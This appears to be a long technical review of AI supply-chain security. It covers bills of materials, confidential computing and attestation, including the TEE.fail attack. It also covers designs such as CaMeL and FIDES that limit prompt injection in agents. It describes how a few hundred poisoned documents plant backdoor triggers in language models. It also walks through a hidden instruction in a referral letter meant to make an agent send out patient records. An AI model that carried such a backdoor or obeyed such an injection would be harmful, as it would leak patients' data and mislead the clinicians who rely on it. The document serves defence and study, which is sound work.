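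These results are promising but hard to judge. The paper gives no figures for the most useful comparison in its design, how completely each of the three methods recorded the model's parts. The methods section describes a simulated environment, but the evaluation mentions sites of Britain's National Health Service, so it is unclear how much of the testing took place under real conditions. The published sample also labels its model "ai-model", which is not a component type in CycloneDX 1.5. The checking program printed in the paper would not catch this, because it accepts any text in that field. Other organisations' tools might reject the list or overlook the model, although a common format is meant to let them read it.

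### How much software an AI system depends on

A complete bill of materials can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus measured one for 48 open-source projects that together could collect data, train a model and run it. They listed the jobs such a system must do, like storing models or searching documents, and used a language model to suggest projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, showed that someone used it in practice. Then they fixed each project at one version and used standard package managers, the tools that install software, to find all the other software it required.

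| What they counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projects chosen | 48 |
| Packages that the projects list directly | 4,664 |
| Packages after following each package's own requirements | 11,508 |
| Lines of code in the 48 projects | 82.6 million |
| Lines of code in the other packages | 309 million |

The total is about 392 million lines, so each line in the projects the builder chose comes with nearly four others. Shared infrastructure, such as software that packages and monitors other programs, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects. A flaw in this infrastructure can affect data collection, training and daily use at the same time.

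The hospital would need far less, since it runs a finished model and can leave out the training software. Probably no organisation runs exactly these 48 projects, and much of the installed code may never run. But the count also leaves out some software that a real system needs, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace what C and C++ projects depend on, and their map omits links that appear only when a program runs, such as those to graphics drivers. The figures show how much code an owner might have to trust, but they don't measure how much of it is unsafe.

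### Four gaps in the record

Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that methods for tracking ordinary software leave four gaps when applied to AI. They base this argument on their analysis of how AI systems work and on past incidents, and the measurement does not test it.

The verifiability gap arises because nobody can repeat a training run exactly. An outsider can check some ordinary programs for tampering by building the same source code again and comparing hashes. But training involves many processors that add rounded numbers in a varying order, and the order affects the result. For example, a computer that rounded to a whole number after every addition would calculate 0.4 + 0.4 + 10 as 11 from left to right but 10 from right to left. Over millions of training steps, such differences produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. An attacker who controls the training computers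 could produce a poisoned model with a valid signature and build record.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose letting outsiders repeat and check the steps that give the same result every time, such as cleaning the data or compressing the finished model. Only the training step would then depend on evidence that the supplier followed the stated process.

The versioning gap concerns parts that work together only in certain versions. Suppose the hospital's assistant searches medical guidelines through an index that one version of a program created. If an engineer updates the program without rebuilding the index, the searches get worse without any error message. Package managers don't track this dependence. Cesarano and Monperrus want a file that locks the whole combination of versions, but a customer can't lock the version of a model on a supplier's server unless the supplier cooperates. They cite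 a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

Such changes are hard to trace because an AI system may continue to give plausible but worse answers, whereas ordinary software often crashes when two parts don't fit. Engineers could trace them by labelling every answer with the versions of the model, instructions, filters and search index used to produce it. If specialists at the hospital began correcting more drafts in March, the engineers could then check what had changed that month.

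A model's ancestors and descendants are hard to trace because a developer can merge two models or train a small model to imitate a large one, and others can adapt the result again. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to all the models derived from it. A bill of materials describes only one system, so to trace a family of models, suppliers would have to share records that refer to one another. Many have commercial or legal reasons to keep their training data secret.

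### Which problems developers report

Developers discuss software problems more often than poisoned data. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and related GitHub projects. They trained a small language model to identify discussions about security, and it found most of the 312,868 in their final dataset. They then read a sample of 753 posts and sorted the contents into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution, allowing more than one of each per post.

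| Subject | Times a problem appeared | Times a solution appeared |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Unsafe loading of files such as pickles appeared 85 times. One of the most common solutions was to upgrade, replace or remove a package with a known flaw. For problems with models, developers often changed the instructions or filtered the output, which left the weakness in the model itself.

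The table can't show how many problems developers solved, because a solution under one subject sometimes fixes a problem under another. Nguyen and colleagues also define security broadly. Their largest group of problems, with 325 mentions, is incompatible files and programs that cause crashes or instability, usually without any attacker. A lack of reports about data does not mean that the data is safe, because a poisoned document, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed.

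### A genuine model with poisoned data

Suppose the supplier trained the letter-drafting model partly on public web pages, and an attacker had planted documents on some of them. The supplier signs the model honestly and the hospital verifies every hash, but the model still has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If the attacker chose an unusual phrase as the trigger, the laboratory would probably miss the backdoor, because none of its 3,000 test letters would contain that phrase.

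*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a large training set dilutes the effect of a few bad documents. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data.

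Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen word pieces. The researchers wanted the model to produce nonsense whenever the trigger appeared. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total. They measured success by comparing how random each model's output was with and without the trigger.

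With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not work reliably. With 250, it worked at every size, even though the share of poisoned text differed greatly:

| Model size (number of weights) | Usual training text (word pieces) | Approximate share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
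| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack on the largest model required 250 poisoned documents. It would have required about 5,400 if the attacker had needed to poison the same share of the training data for every model. More clean data therefore gave little protection. A supplier could know the source of 99.99% of its training text, and the remaining 0.01% could still contain enough poisoned documents for the attack.

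Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, including in experiments where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. When they trained models from scratch, they tested a simpler behaviour, producing nonsense, which is easy to measure and which a specialist at the hospital would notice at once. It is uncertain whether 250 documents could teach a much larger model something subtler, such as recommending the wrong medicine, and whether that behaviour would survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe.

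Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024) that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60. Each dataset was a list of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and put up new images. Publishing a hash of every image would let developers detect such replacements, but not images that were already malicious when they were added to the list.

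Suppliers therefore have to examine the data as well as its origin, and limit who can add to it. Good records are most useful after someone finds a poisoned source, because the supplier can use the collection records that ETSI recommends to identify which releases were trained on it and tell the hospitals to stop using them. Until then, the hospital relies on its record gateway and the specialists who approve the letters.

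## Proving which software is running

A hospital that runs the letter-drafting model on its own servers can hash the files each time it loads them. If it uses the supplier's servers or rents some from a cloud company, it has to send every referral letter to a computer that someone else controls. The operator could run the right model with altered software that saves a copy of each letter. Even if the software is unaltered, an administrator could read the letters from the computer's memory while the model processes them.

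Encrypting the letters on their way to the server doesn't prevent this, because the model needs them in readable form. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that an ordinary server also holds the model's answers and weights unencrypted in memory. Exposed weights are a concern for a supplier that lets its model run on a customer's machines. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) judged them too slow for AI by many orders of magnitude in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security firm NCC Group.

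### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a processor mode that isolates and encrypts a program's memory to keep the host from reading it. The host is the operating system and other software that manage the machine. The encryption key stays inside the processor, so an administrator can still stop the program, but copying its memory yields only encrypted data. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, so a supplier can often move an existing application into a protected one with few changes.

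From a distance, the hospital can't see whether the supplier has switched this mode on, or which program is inside. It needs attestation, signed evidence from hardware of which software is running on it. For a referral letter, the exchange could work like this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads. The result is called a measurement.
2. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in the protected memory.
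3. The hospital's program asks for evidence and sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The hardware signs a report with the measurement, the public key and the random number. Its signing key has a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer.
5. The hospital's program checks the signature and compares the measurement with a value that the hospital has approved.
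6. If they match, the program encrypts the letter so that only the holder of the private key can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

A supplier can protect its weights in the same way, by delivering them encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine that attests that it is running the approved software.

The value of the exchange depends on how the hospital chose the approved measurement in step 5. If the hospital just accepted a hash from the supplier, a match proves only that the server runs the software the supplier intended, including any function meant to copy letters. To learn more, someone has to examine the program behind the hash. The measurement also covers only what the designers included in it. If the software loads the weights after it starts and nothing measures them, the report provides no evidence about which model is answering.

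### Adding the graphics processor

Most large language models run on graphics processors, whose memory is outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's recent graphics processors therefore have a confidential mode. As Asad and Grunseid describe it, the graphics processor starts in a protected state, and its hardware and driver encrypt everything that passes between it and the main processor. If a model is too large for one graphics processor and runs on several, the hardware and driver also encrypt the traffic between those processors.

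The graphics processor produces its own attestation report, so the hospital has to check two reports and make sure that both come from the same computer. Otherwise an operator could send a genuine report from a protected graphics processor while running the model on an unprotected one.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a complete architecture around attestation, for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to handle. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced it in 2024, sets five requirements:

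- Stateless computation: the servers use personal data only to answer the request, and keep none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the technology itself enforces the protections, without relying on outside components such as the machines that distribute requests.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen user without attempting a broad attack on the system.
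- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run the same software.

Apple left remote login out of the servers and replaced general logging with a fixed set of audited records. Each server discards the key to its storage at every restart, so any data left there becomes unreadable. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, so an attacker who had taken over one server could not easily steer a particular person's requests to it.

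Before sending a request, the phone gets a list of available servers and checks their certificates and attestations. It encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Apple can add releases to this log but can't remove one without detection. To run a version that copied requests, Apple would have to list it in the log before any phone would accept it.

However, Apple publishes the software itself up to 90 days after the log entry. Phones could rely on a release for three months before any outsider could read it. The log makes it likely that someone would eventually discover a malicious version, which may deter Apple or an insider from releasing one, but it wouldn't protect the people who used the service in the meantime.

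According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can download each release and run it on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. They can also read the source code of some components, such as the ones that check attestations and filter the logs. Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

The research environment imitates the server's security chip in software and uses an adapted startup process, so researchers can't use it to check that the real chips work as Apple describes. Apple designs those chips, certifies their keys and signs the software. If it certified a key that it held outside a genuine server, phones would accept that key, and researchers couldn't detect this by reading the published software. To guard against tampering by others, Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it,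 and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre. Users still have to trust Apple to carry out the process honestly.

Statelessness also has limits. In *PCC* (2024), an early critique, the security firm Trail of Bits argued that servers probably can't compute without leaving a trace if they train models as well as run them. Apple had mentioned only running them. By July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents, Apple's security guide listed an agent with "bounded cross-request state". Such an agent has to keep some data between the requests in a conversation, so users' privacy depends partly on when the servers delete that data.

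In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of every machine in the Google part of the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so a signing key stolen from one of them shouldn't be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation. Some of these protections weren't in place at the announcement, and Apple planned to add them over the summer.

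### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a service with similar aims in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), requests pass through AMD-based trusted execution environments to models on the company's own AI processors, which have comparable protections.

Google's system differs from Apple's mainly in who checks the attestation. The phone confirms only that the server can use a particular key. Google's internal services check the server's measurement against internal values and let only approved servers use the key.

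| | Apple's 2024 design | Google's 2025 design |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurement with an approved value | The user's device, using a public log | Google's internal services |
| What the company publishes | Every production release, plus source code for some parts | Hashes of the server programs |
| Who can examine the programs | Anyone with a suitable Mac | Auditors whom Google admits |
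| Who makes the AI processors | Apple | Google |

A published hash lets an outsider check later whether a file is the one Google used, but doesn't reveal what the program does. To learn that, users depend on reviews like the one Google commissioned from Anderson and colleagues. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. They found, among other problems, that an attacker might be able to identify a user from the timing of traffic through the relay, though they thought this would be hard to exploit. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform.

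Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google's design protects users well against a rogue administrator. It doesn't protect them from Google as a whole, which could approve an altered server that copies their data. They considered this unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware could always add a way to extract data. That argument applies equally to Apple's chips but is weaker for software, where Apple's log would expose an altered server that Google's internal check could conceal. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

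### How much confidential mode slows a model

Researchers have measured losses in throughput, the amount of text a system produces in a given time, of about 1% to 40%. The losses vary mainly because encryption slows traffic to and from the graphics processor, while calculations inside it run at almost normal speed, so systems that send a lot of data or many small commands slow down more.

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found modest performance losses on NVIDIA's H100, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B on the newer H200. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla-owned Anonym, measured larger losses in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, where they sent requests to two models at a steady rate. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reported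 the largest losses of any independent test in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. They repeatedly swapped models in and out of the graphics processor, which had to decrypt a new set of weights each time.

| Measurement | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language models with various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
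| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several language models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly long answers, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Standard release of the serving software SGLang | 35–39% |

Some of these percentages differ from the published ones because they give the loss as a share of the faster speed. Wang and colleagues write that throughput "drops by 17.7%" for Mistral-7B, but they divided the difference by the slower speed. The model went from 1,459 word pieces a second to 1,239, a loss of 15%. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, which means a loss of 31–41% with it.

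Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so their low figures need independent confirmation. Their explanation for the high figures is still useful. On a B200, sending one command to the graphics processor took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They wrote a small test program that sent about 181 commands per step, and confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the commands in advance for the graphics processor to run as a single unit, the step took only 4% longer. An owner who finds a 35% loss should therefore check the software settings before buying more hardware. Training is harder to speed up. On eight B200s it lost 10–13%, because the processors constantly exchange encrypted data.

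Average performance losses can also understate the slowdown at busy times. In confidential mode, the larger model tested by Wang and colleagues reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 normally. They suggest planning for 15–25% extra capacity on a similar system. They had switched off Secure Boot, the feature that allows a machine to start only signed software, so they measured the speed of a setup that may not be fully secure.

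The hospital group could probably accept any of these losses. Its drafts wait for a specialist to read them anyway, and 20% extra capacity would mean one more server for every five.

### The TEE.fail attack

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. The attacker needs control of the operating system and physical access to the server, to place a device between the processor and its memory (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Earlier work had put the cost of such a device at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

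The device captures only encrypted data, but Intel had accepted a weaker form of encryption so that servers could encrypt far more memory. When a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted versions are identical. By looking for these repetitions, the researchers recovered a secret key used in Intel's attestation from a fully updated machine.

With that key, they could sign false reports to convince a client that an unprotected computer was running approved software in a trusted execution environment. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer. The attack therefore undermines the guarantee the hospital relied on when it released its letters, and an attacker can send the false report from a machine other than the one they opened.

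In its notice *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025), Intel repeated its position that its product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same view and planned no firmware update, according to the research forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

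The risk of a physical attack depends on who has the server. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home if it passes attestation, so a dishonest member can open their own computer at leisure. In a guarded data centre, the attacker would need someone inside. Confidential computing still shuts out administrators who can log in but can't touch the hardware. However, a hospital that adopted attestation to avoid trusting the cloud company still has to trust it to guard its data centres.

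Chuang and colleagues recommend that clients also verify a machine's location, or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Apple's ledger of machines in Google's data centres could serve a similar purpose. Apple's original design treated people with physical access as potential attackers, which Intel and AMD do not. It also limited how many requests an attacker could read by capturing any one server.

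### Attested software can still be unsafe

Even a genuine report shows only which program is running, and that program may still have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that sets up Apple's servers when they start. The software unpacked files without checking where it was putting them, so an attacker who controlled a server's configuration could write files with the highest privileges. The researcher used this flaw to send records about the server's AI requests to his own machine. In Apple's published source code, a function for validating part of the configuration was empty.

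A server with this flaw would have matched the public log, because the flawed program was the official one. But the researcher used Apple's Virtual Research Environment to find the flaw, and if Apple had published only a hash, he would have had no program to examine. Apple paid him $150,000.

The same limit applies to models. A trusted execution environment would run a poisoned model exactly as the supplier released it, backdoor included.

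Attestation can still make other evidence, such as a laboratory's test results, more useful. If the supplier includes the weights, standing instructions and input filter in the measurement, the hospital can confirm before sending each letter that the remote server is running the configuration the laboratory tested.

The three letters that misled the model in the laboratory would also mislead it on an attested server, because it would read the same hidden instructions in protected memory.

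## Designing agents to limit the effect of untrusted text

Since the hospital group can't rely on its model to ignore hidden instructions, it has to decide how much a misled model can do. A filter for malicious text would reduce the number of letters with hidden instructions that reach the model. Alternatively, the group could design the assistant so that nothing written in a letter can determine which action it takes.

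### Why a filter gives weaker assurance

A filter classifies each letter by its wording, which the attacker controls. Referral letters are especially difficult to filter because honest ones are also full of requests, such as "please send me the scan results". A strict filter would block some honest letters, and a lenient one would let some attacks through. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) conclude that filters make attacks harder, since an attack has to work on both the filter and the agent's own model, but can't guarantee to stop every attack. Adaptive testing has defeated many published filters. When a filter misses a malicious letter, the agent still has all its tools, so the damage can be as great as it would have been without the filter.

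Suppose instead that the assistant cannot send anything to an address outside the hospital's directory. An engineer can confirm this by reading the ordinary code between the model and the mail service, and the conclusion holds even for untrusted text worded in ways that nobody has tried.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but even if it is only likely, designers have good reason to put the main protection outside the model and keep the filter as an extra.

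Asking a person to confirm every action isn't a complete solution either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a vigilant person can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action that could do harm. Each pattern gives up some of the agent's flexibility to achieve this.

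In the action-selector pattern, the model picks an action from a fixed list, such as sending a customer a link to their last order, and then stops. It never sees the results of the action, so text in the order database can't mislead it. But the agent can't do anything its designers left off the list, and it can't summarise or react to what an action finds.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any results. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then writing one email to the boss. A malicious calendar entry could change the text of that email but could not make the assistant send another. This also prevents the agent from adapting its plan to what it reads, and the protection is weak if the planned actions are powerful. An agent that has committed only to finding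 and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public folder.

The map-reduce pattern prevents one document from affecting how the agent treats another. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers in a narrow format, such as "yes" or "no" to whether the document is an invoice. The agent then combines the answers. A malicious file can still cause the model to count it as an invoice, but its author could have done that by sending a fake invoice. This pattern doesn't suit tasks that require reading several documents side by side, and it loses any detail that doesn't fit the format.

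The dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison described in 2023, divides work between two large language models (LLMs). One model plans the work and uses tools but may not read untrusted text, so it passes that text to the other model, which has no tools. The second model's answer goes into a named variable that the planning model can pass on but not read, and an ordinary program fills in the contents when a tool needs them. The planning model therefore has to work without seeing the answer, and some tasks are hard to divide in this way.

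The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list of actions with a complete program, which the model writes before any outside text arrives. A program can handle more complicated work than a list because it can repeat steps and choose between branches, but the model has to write branches in advance for every case that needs one. Outside text still can't add a step, though it can change the data that the existing steps process.

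Context minimisation guards against instructions in the user's own text by deleting that text before the model writes its answer. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the message into a database search, then deletes the message, so the model answers from the search results alone. The model therefore can't respond to anything the search left out, including an honest second question.

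Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of application, including an email assistant and a medical chatbot. These are design exercises without measured attack rates. The researchers think general-purpose agents built on today's kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they advise builders to design each agent for one application and to combine several patterns.

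### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns in a working system. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe three main parts, called here the planner, the reader and the interpreter:

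- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request but no outside data. It writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
- The reader is a language model without tools. The program calls it whenever a step involves understanding outside text, for example to find a client's name in an email.
- The interpreter is ordinary software. It runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results where the planner can't see them.

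Separating the planner from the reader stops outside text from adding an action, but the text could still change the data that a legitimate action uses. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. When the program calculates a new value from several others, the interpreter records which values it came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tool, the data and the labels, then allows or refuses the call.

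Suppose a specialist at the hospital types, "Draft a reply to this referral for the practice that sent it." The planner might write this program:

```python
letter = read_letter(case)
record = read_record(case.patient)
draft = ask_reader("Draft a reply to this referral", letter, record)
submit_for_approval(draft, recipient=directory_address(case.practice))
```

The interpreter would label the values like this:

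| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `letter` | The outside practice, so untrusted | Hospital staff and the practice |
| `record` | The record gateway | Hospital staff and the practice |
| `draft` | The letter and the record, so untrusted | Those who may read both |
| `recipient` | The hospital's directory | Hospital staff |

Suppose the letter contains a hidden instruction to send the patient's record to an outside address. The planner finished the program before any software opened the letter, so the instruction can't add a fifth line. The reader processes the instruction and may follow it, but it can only return text. It might write the outside address into the draft, where the specialist could notice it. The interpreter then runs the last line with the address from the directory.

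The policy becomes essential if the specialist asks for a reply "to the address given in the letter". The planner would then have the reader extract that address, so the attacker could supply his own and the program would still run as planned. A policy that accepts only recipients from the directory would stop the message, because the address's label shows that it came from the letter. A policy based on who may read the record would also stop it. If the hospital had written neither policy, CaMeL would let the call through, and the only protection left would be the mail service's own rule to take addresses from the directory.

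The hospital also has to choose the labels carefully. If it labelled the record as readable only by its own staff, the policy would block every reply, since every draft draws on the record. If it labelled a patient's whole file as readable by the practice, a malicious letter could extract notes unrelated to the referral. The label in the table is safe only if the record gateway supplies just the fields that the practice may see, and a person has to list those fields.

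The hospital would not need the planner if it only used the system for referrals. The steps are the same for every letter, so an engineer could write the four lines once and have a colleague review them. CaMeL's planner is more useful if specialists make many different requests that no engineer could prepare for.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The agent makes only the tool calls in a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information, and the interpreter enforces the policies on each of those calls. This guarantee holds even if the reader fails to resist an attack, provided that the labels and policies are correct, the interpreter and tools work as intended, and the request is trustworthy. If the specialist pasted a paragraph of the letter into her request, the planner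 would read any instruction hidden in it.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the text is true. The letter could still make the reader recommend the wrong medicine, and the interpreter would submit that draft. The guarantee also doesn't prevent outside data from influencing which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program sent urgent cases to a duty doctor and all others to a queue, a letter containing false information could get its patient treated as urgent.

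CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express rules about a whole task, such as "open a ticket before any strong action, and close it before you finish". CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds such rules. It translates the planner's program into a map of every order in which the steps could run, and a checking tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planner receives a description of it and revises the program before any tool has run.

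In one experiment, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans written for an agent that handles security alerts, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The experiment deliberately used rules beyond CaMeL's reach, so the result shows that the gap exists but doesn't measure how often it matters. CaMeLoT can't replace the checks that CaMeL makes while the program runs. It could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies tested, and most of the other six depended on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who has access to a file at that moment.

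### FIDES

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program without seeing any results. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), plans one step at a time and lets the planner see results from trusted sources. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has already seen, FIDES hides it in a variable, a named container like those in the dual-LLM pattern.

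The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. The planner can also read the variable itself, but from then on FIDES treats its decisions as untrusted. One kind of policy permits an important action only if the decision to take it was trusted. Another permits sending a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

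FIDES can also take into account how much information an answer can carry. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. An isolated model can be restricted to answering "yes" or "no", which leaves no room for a hidden instruction, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer. An attacker could still get an unwanted meeting added, but could do the same by sending an ordinary meeting request. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because most of the test tasks didn't need it.

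The formal guarantee covers direct movements of data. Someone who could watch the agent's actions might still infer secret information from their order, and the guarantee doesn't cover clues such as timing or message length.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 tasks and 629 security test cases and acknowledged that its attacks were relatively simple. This matters less for designs that don't depend on recognising the attacker's wording than for filters.

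Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both. The task figures below are averages across the four environments, from runs without attacks. The attack counts come from separate runs and exclude cases that, in the researchers' judgment, AgentDojo wrongly counted as successes.

| Agent | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
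| Ordinary | Off | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary | On | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped all the remaining attacks against both agents. FIDES mainly helped by recovering some of the usefulness lost to the checks. Its advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points when Costa and colleagues used a stronger model, OpenAI's o1.

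The zeros also depend on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A hospital has no list of where attacks will come from, so it could wrongly mark a field as trusted, and an attack through that field could succeed.

The drop in completed tasks varied with the kind of work. Over 40% of the tasks in the banking and Slack environments required the agent to decide what to do from something it read, such as a file with payment instructions, compared with only 5% in the office environment. Banking tasks of this kind often failed with policy checks on, because the checks can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one when both arrive in an untrusted file.

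Nikolaou and colleagues, who didn't build CaMeL, tested it on the 97 tasks without attacks, using Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. It completed 49, with the highest success rate on office tasks (28 of 40) and the lowest on Slack tasks (6 of 21). Both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked 17 legitimate tasks, and 22 failed under both because the planner's program didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planner would probably reduce the 22 failures, but not necessarily the 17 blocked tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't run an unprotected agent for comparison, so it's unclear how many of the 48 uncompleted tasks failed because of CaMeL.

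Other accounts differ on the size of that loss in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, describe it as comparatively modest in AgentDojo evaluations and say CaMeL was much more secure than defences that filter the tools or mark the untrusted text. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss at up to 30% for strict designs, including CaMeL and FIDES.

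### Agents that use screens or other agents

AgentDojo's tools have clear meanings, such as "send email". An agent that operates an ordinary computer works by looking at the screen and clicking, and the same click might close a window or delete a file. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped create CaMeL, adapted it to this kind of work in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their planner writes a program with many branches in advance, and the reader looks at the screen and reports which condition holds. The average program had about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo.

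Their headline result is that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the protected version solved 62 on this measure but only 31 on the first attempt. A user who can't tell which attempt worked would get results closer to the lower figure.

Foerster and colleagues also measured the extra computation. Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Their version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step. The gap would probably be smaller for tasks with fewer steps.

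The design prevented outside text from adding actions, but misleading content on the screen could still steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own program. Policies help less here than on AgentDojo, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Foerster and colleagues tried additional defences, but these didn't reliably stop misleading content from steering the agent.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents that each used CaMeL. The coordinating agent correctly labeled a database's contents as untrusted, but then included them without the label in its request to the next agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data separately and keeps the labels attached.

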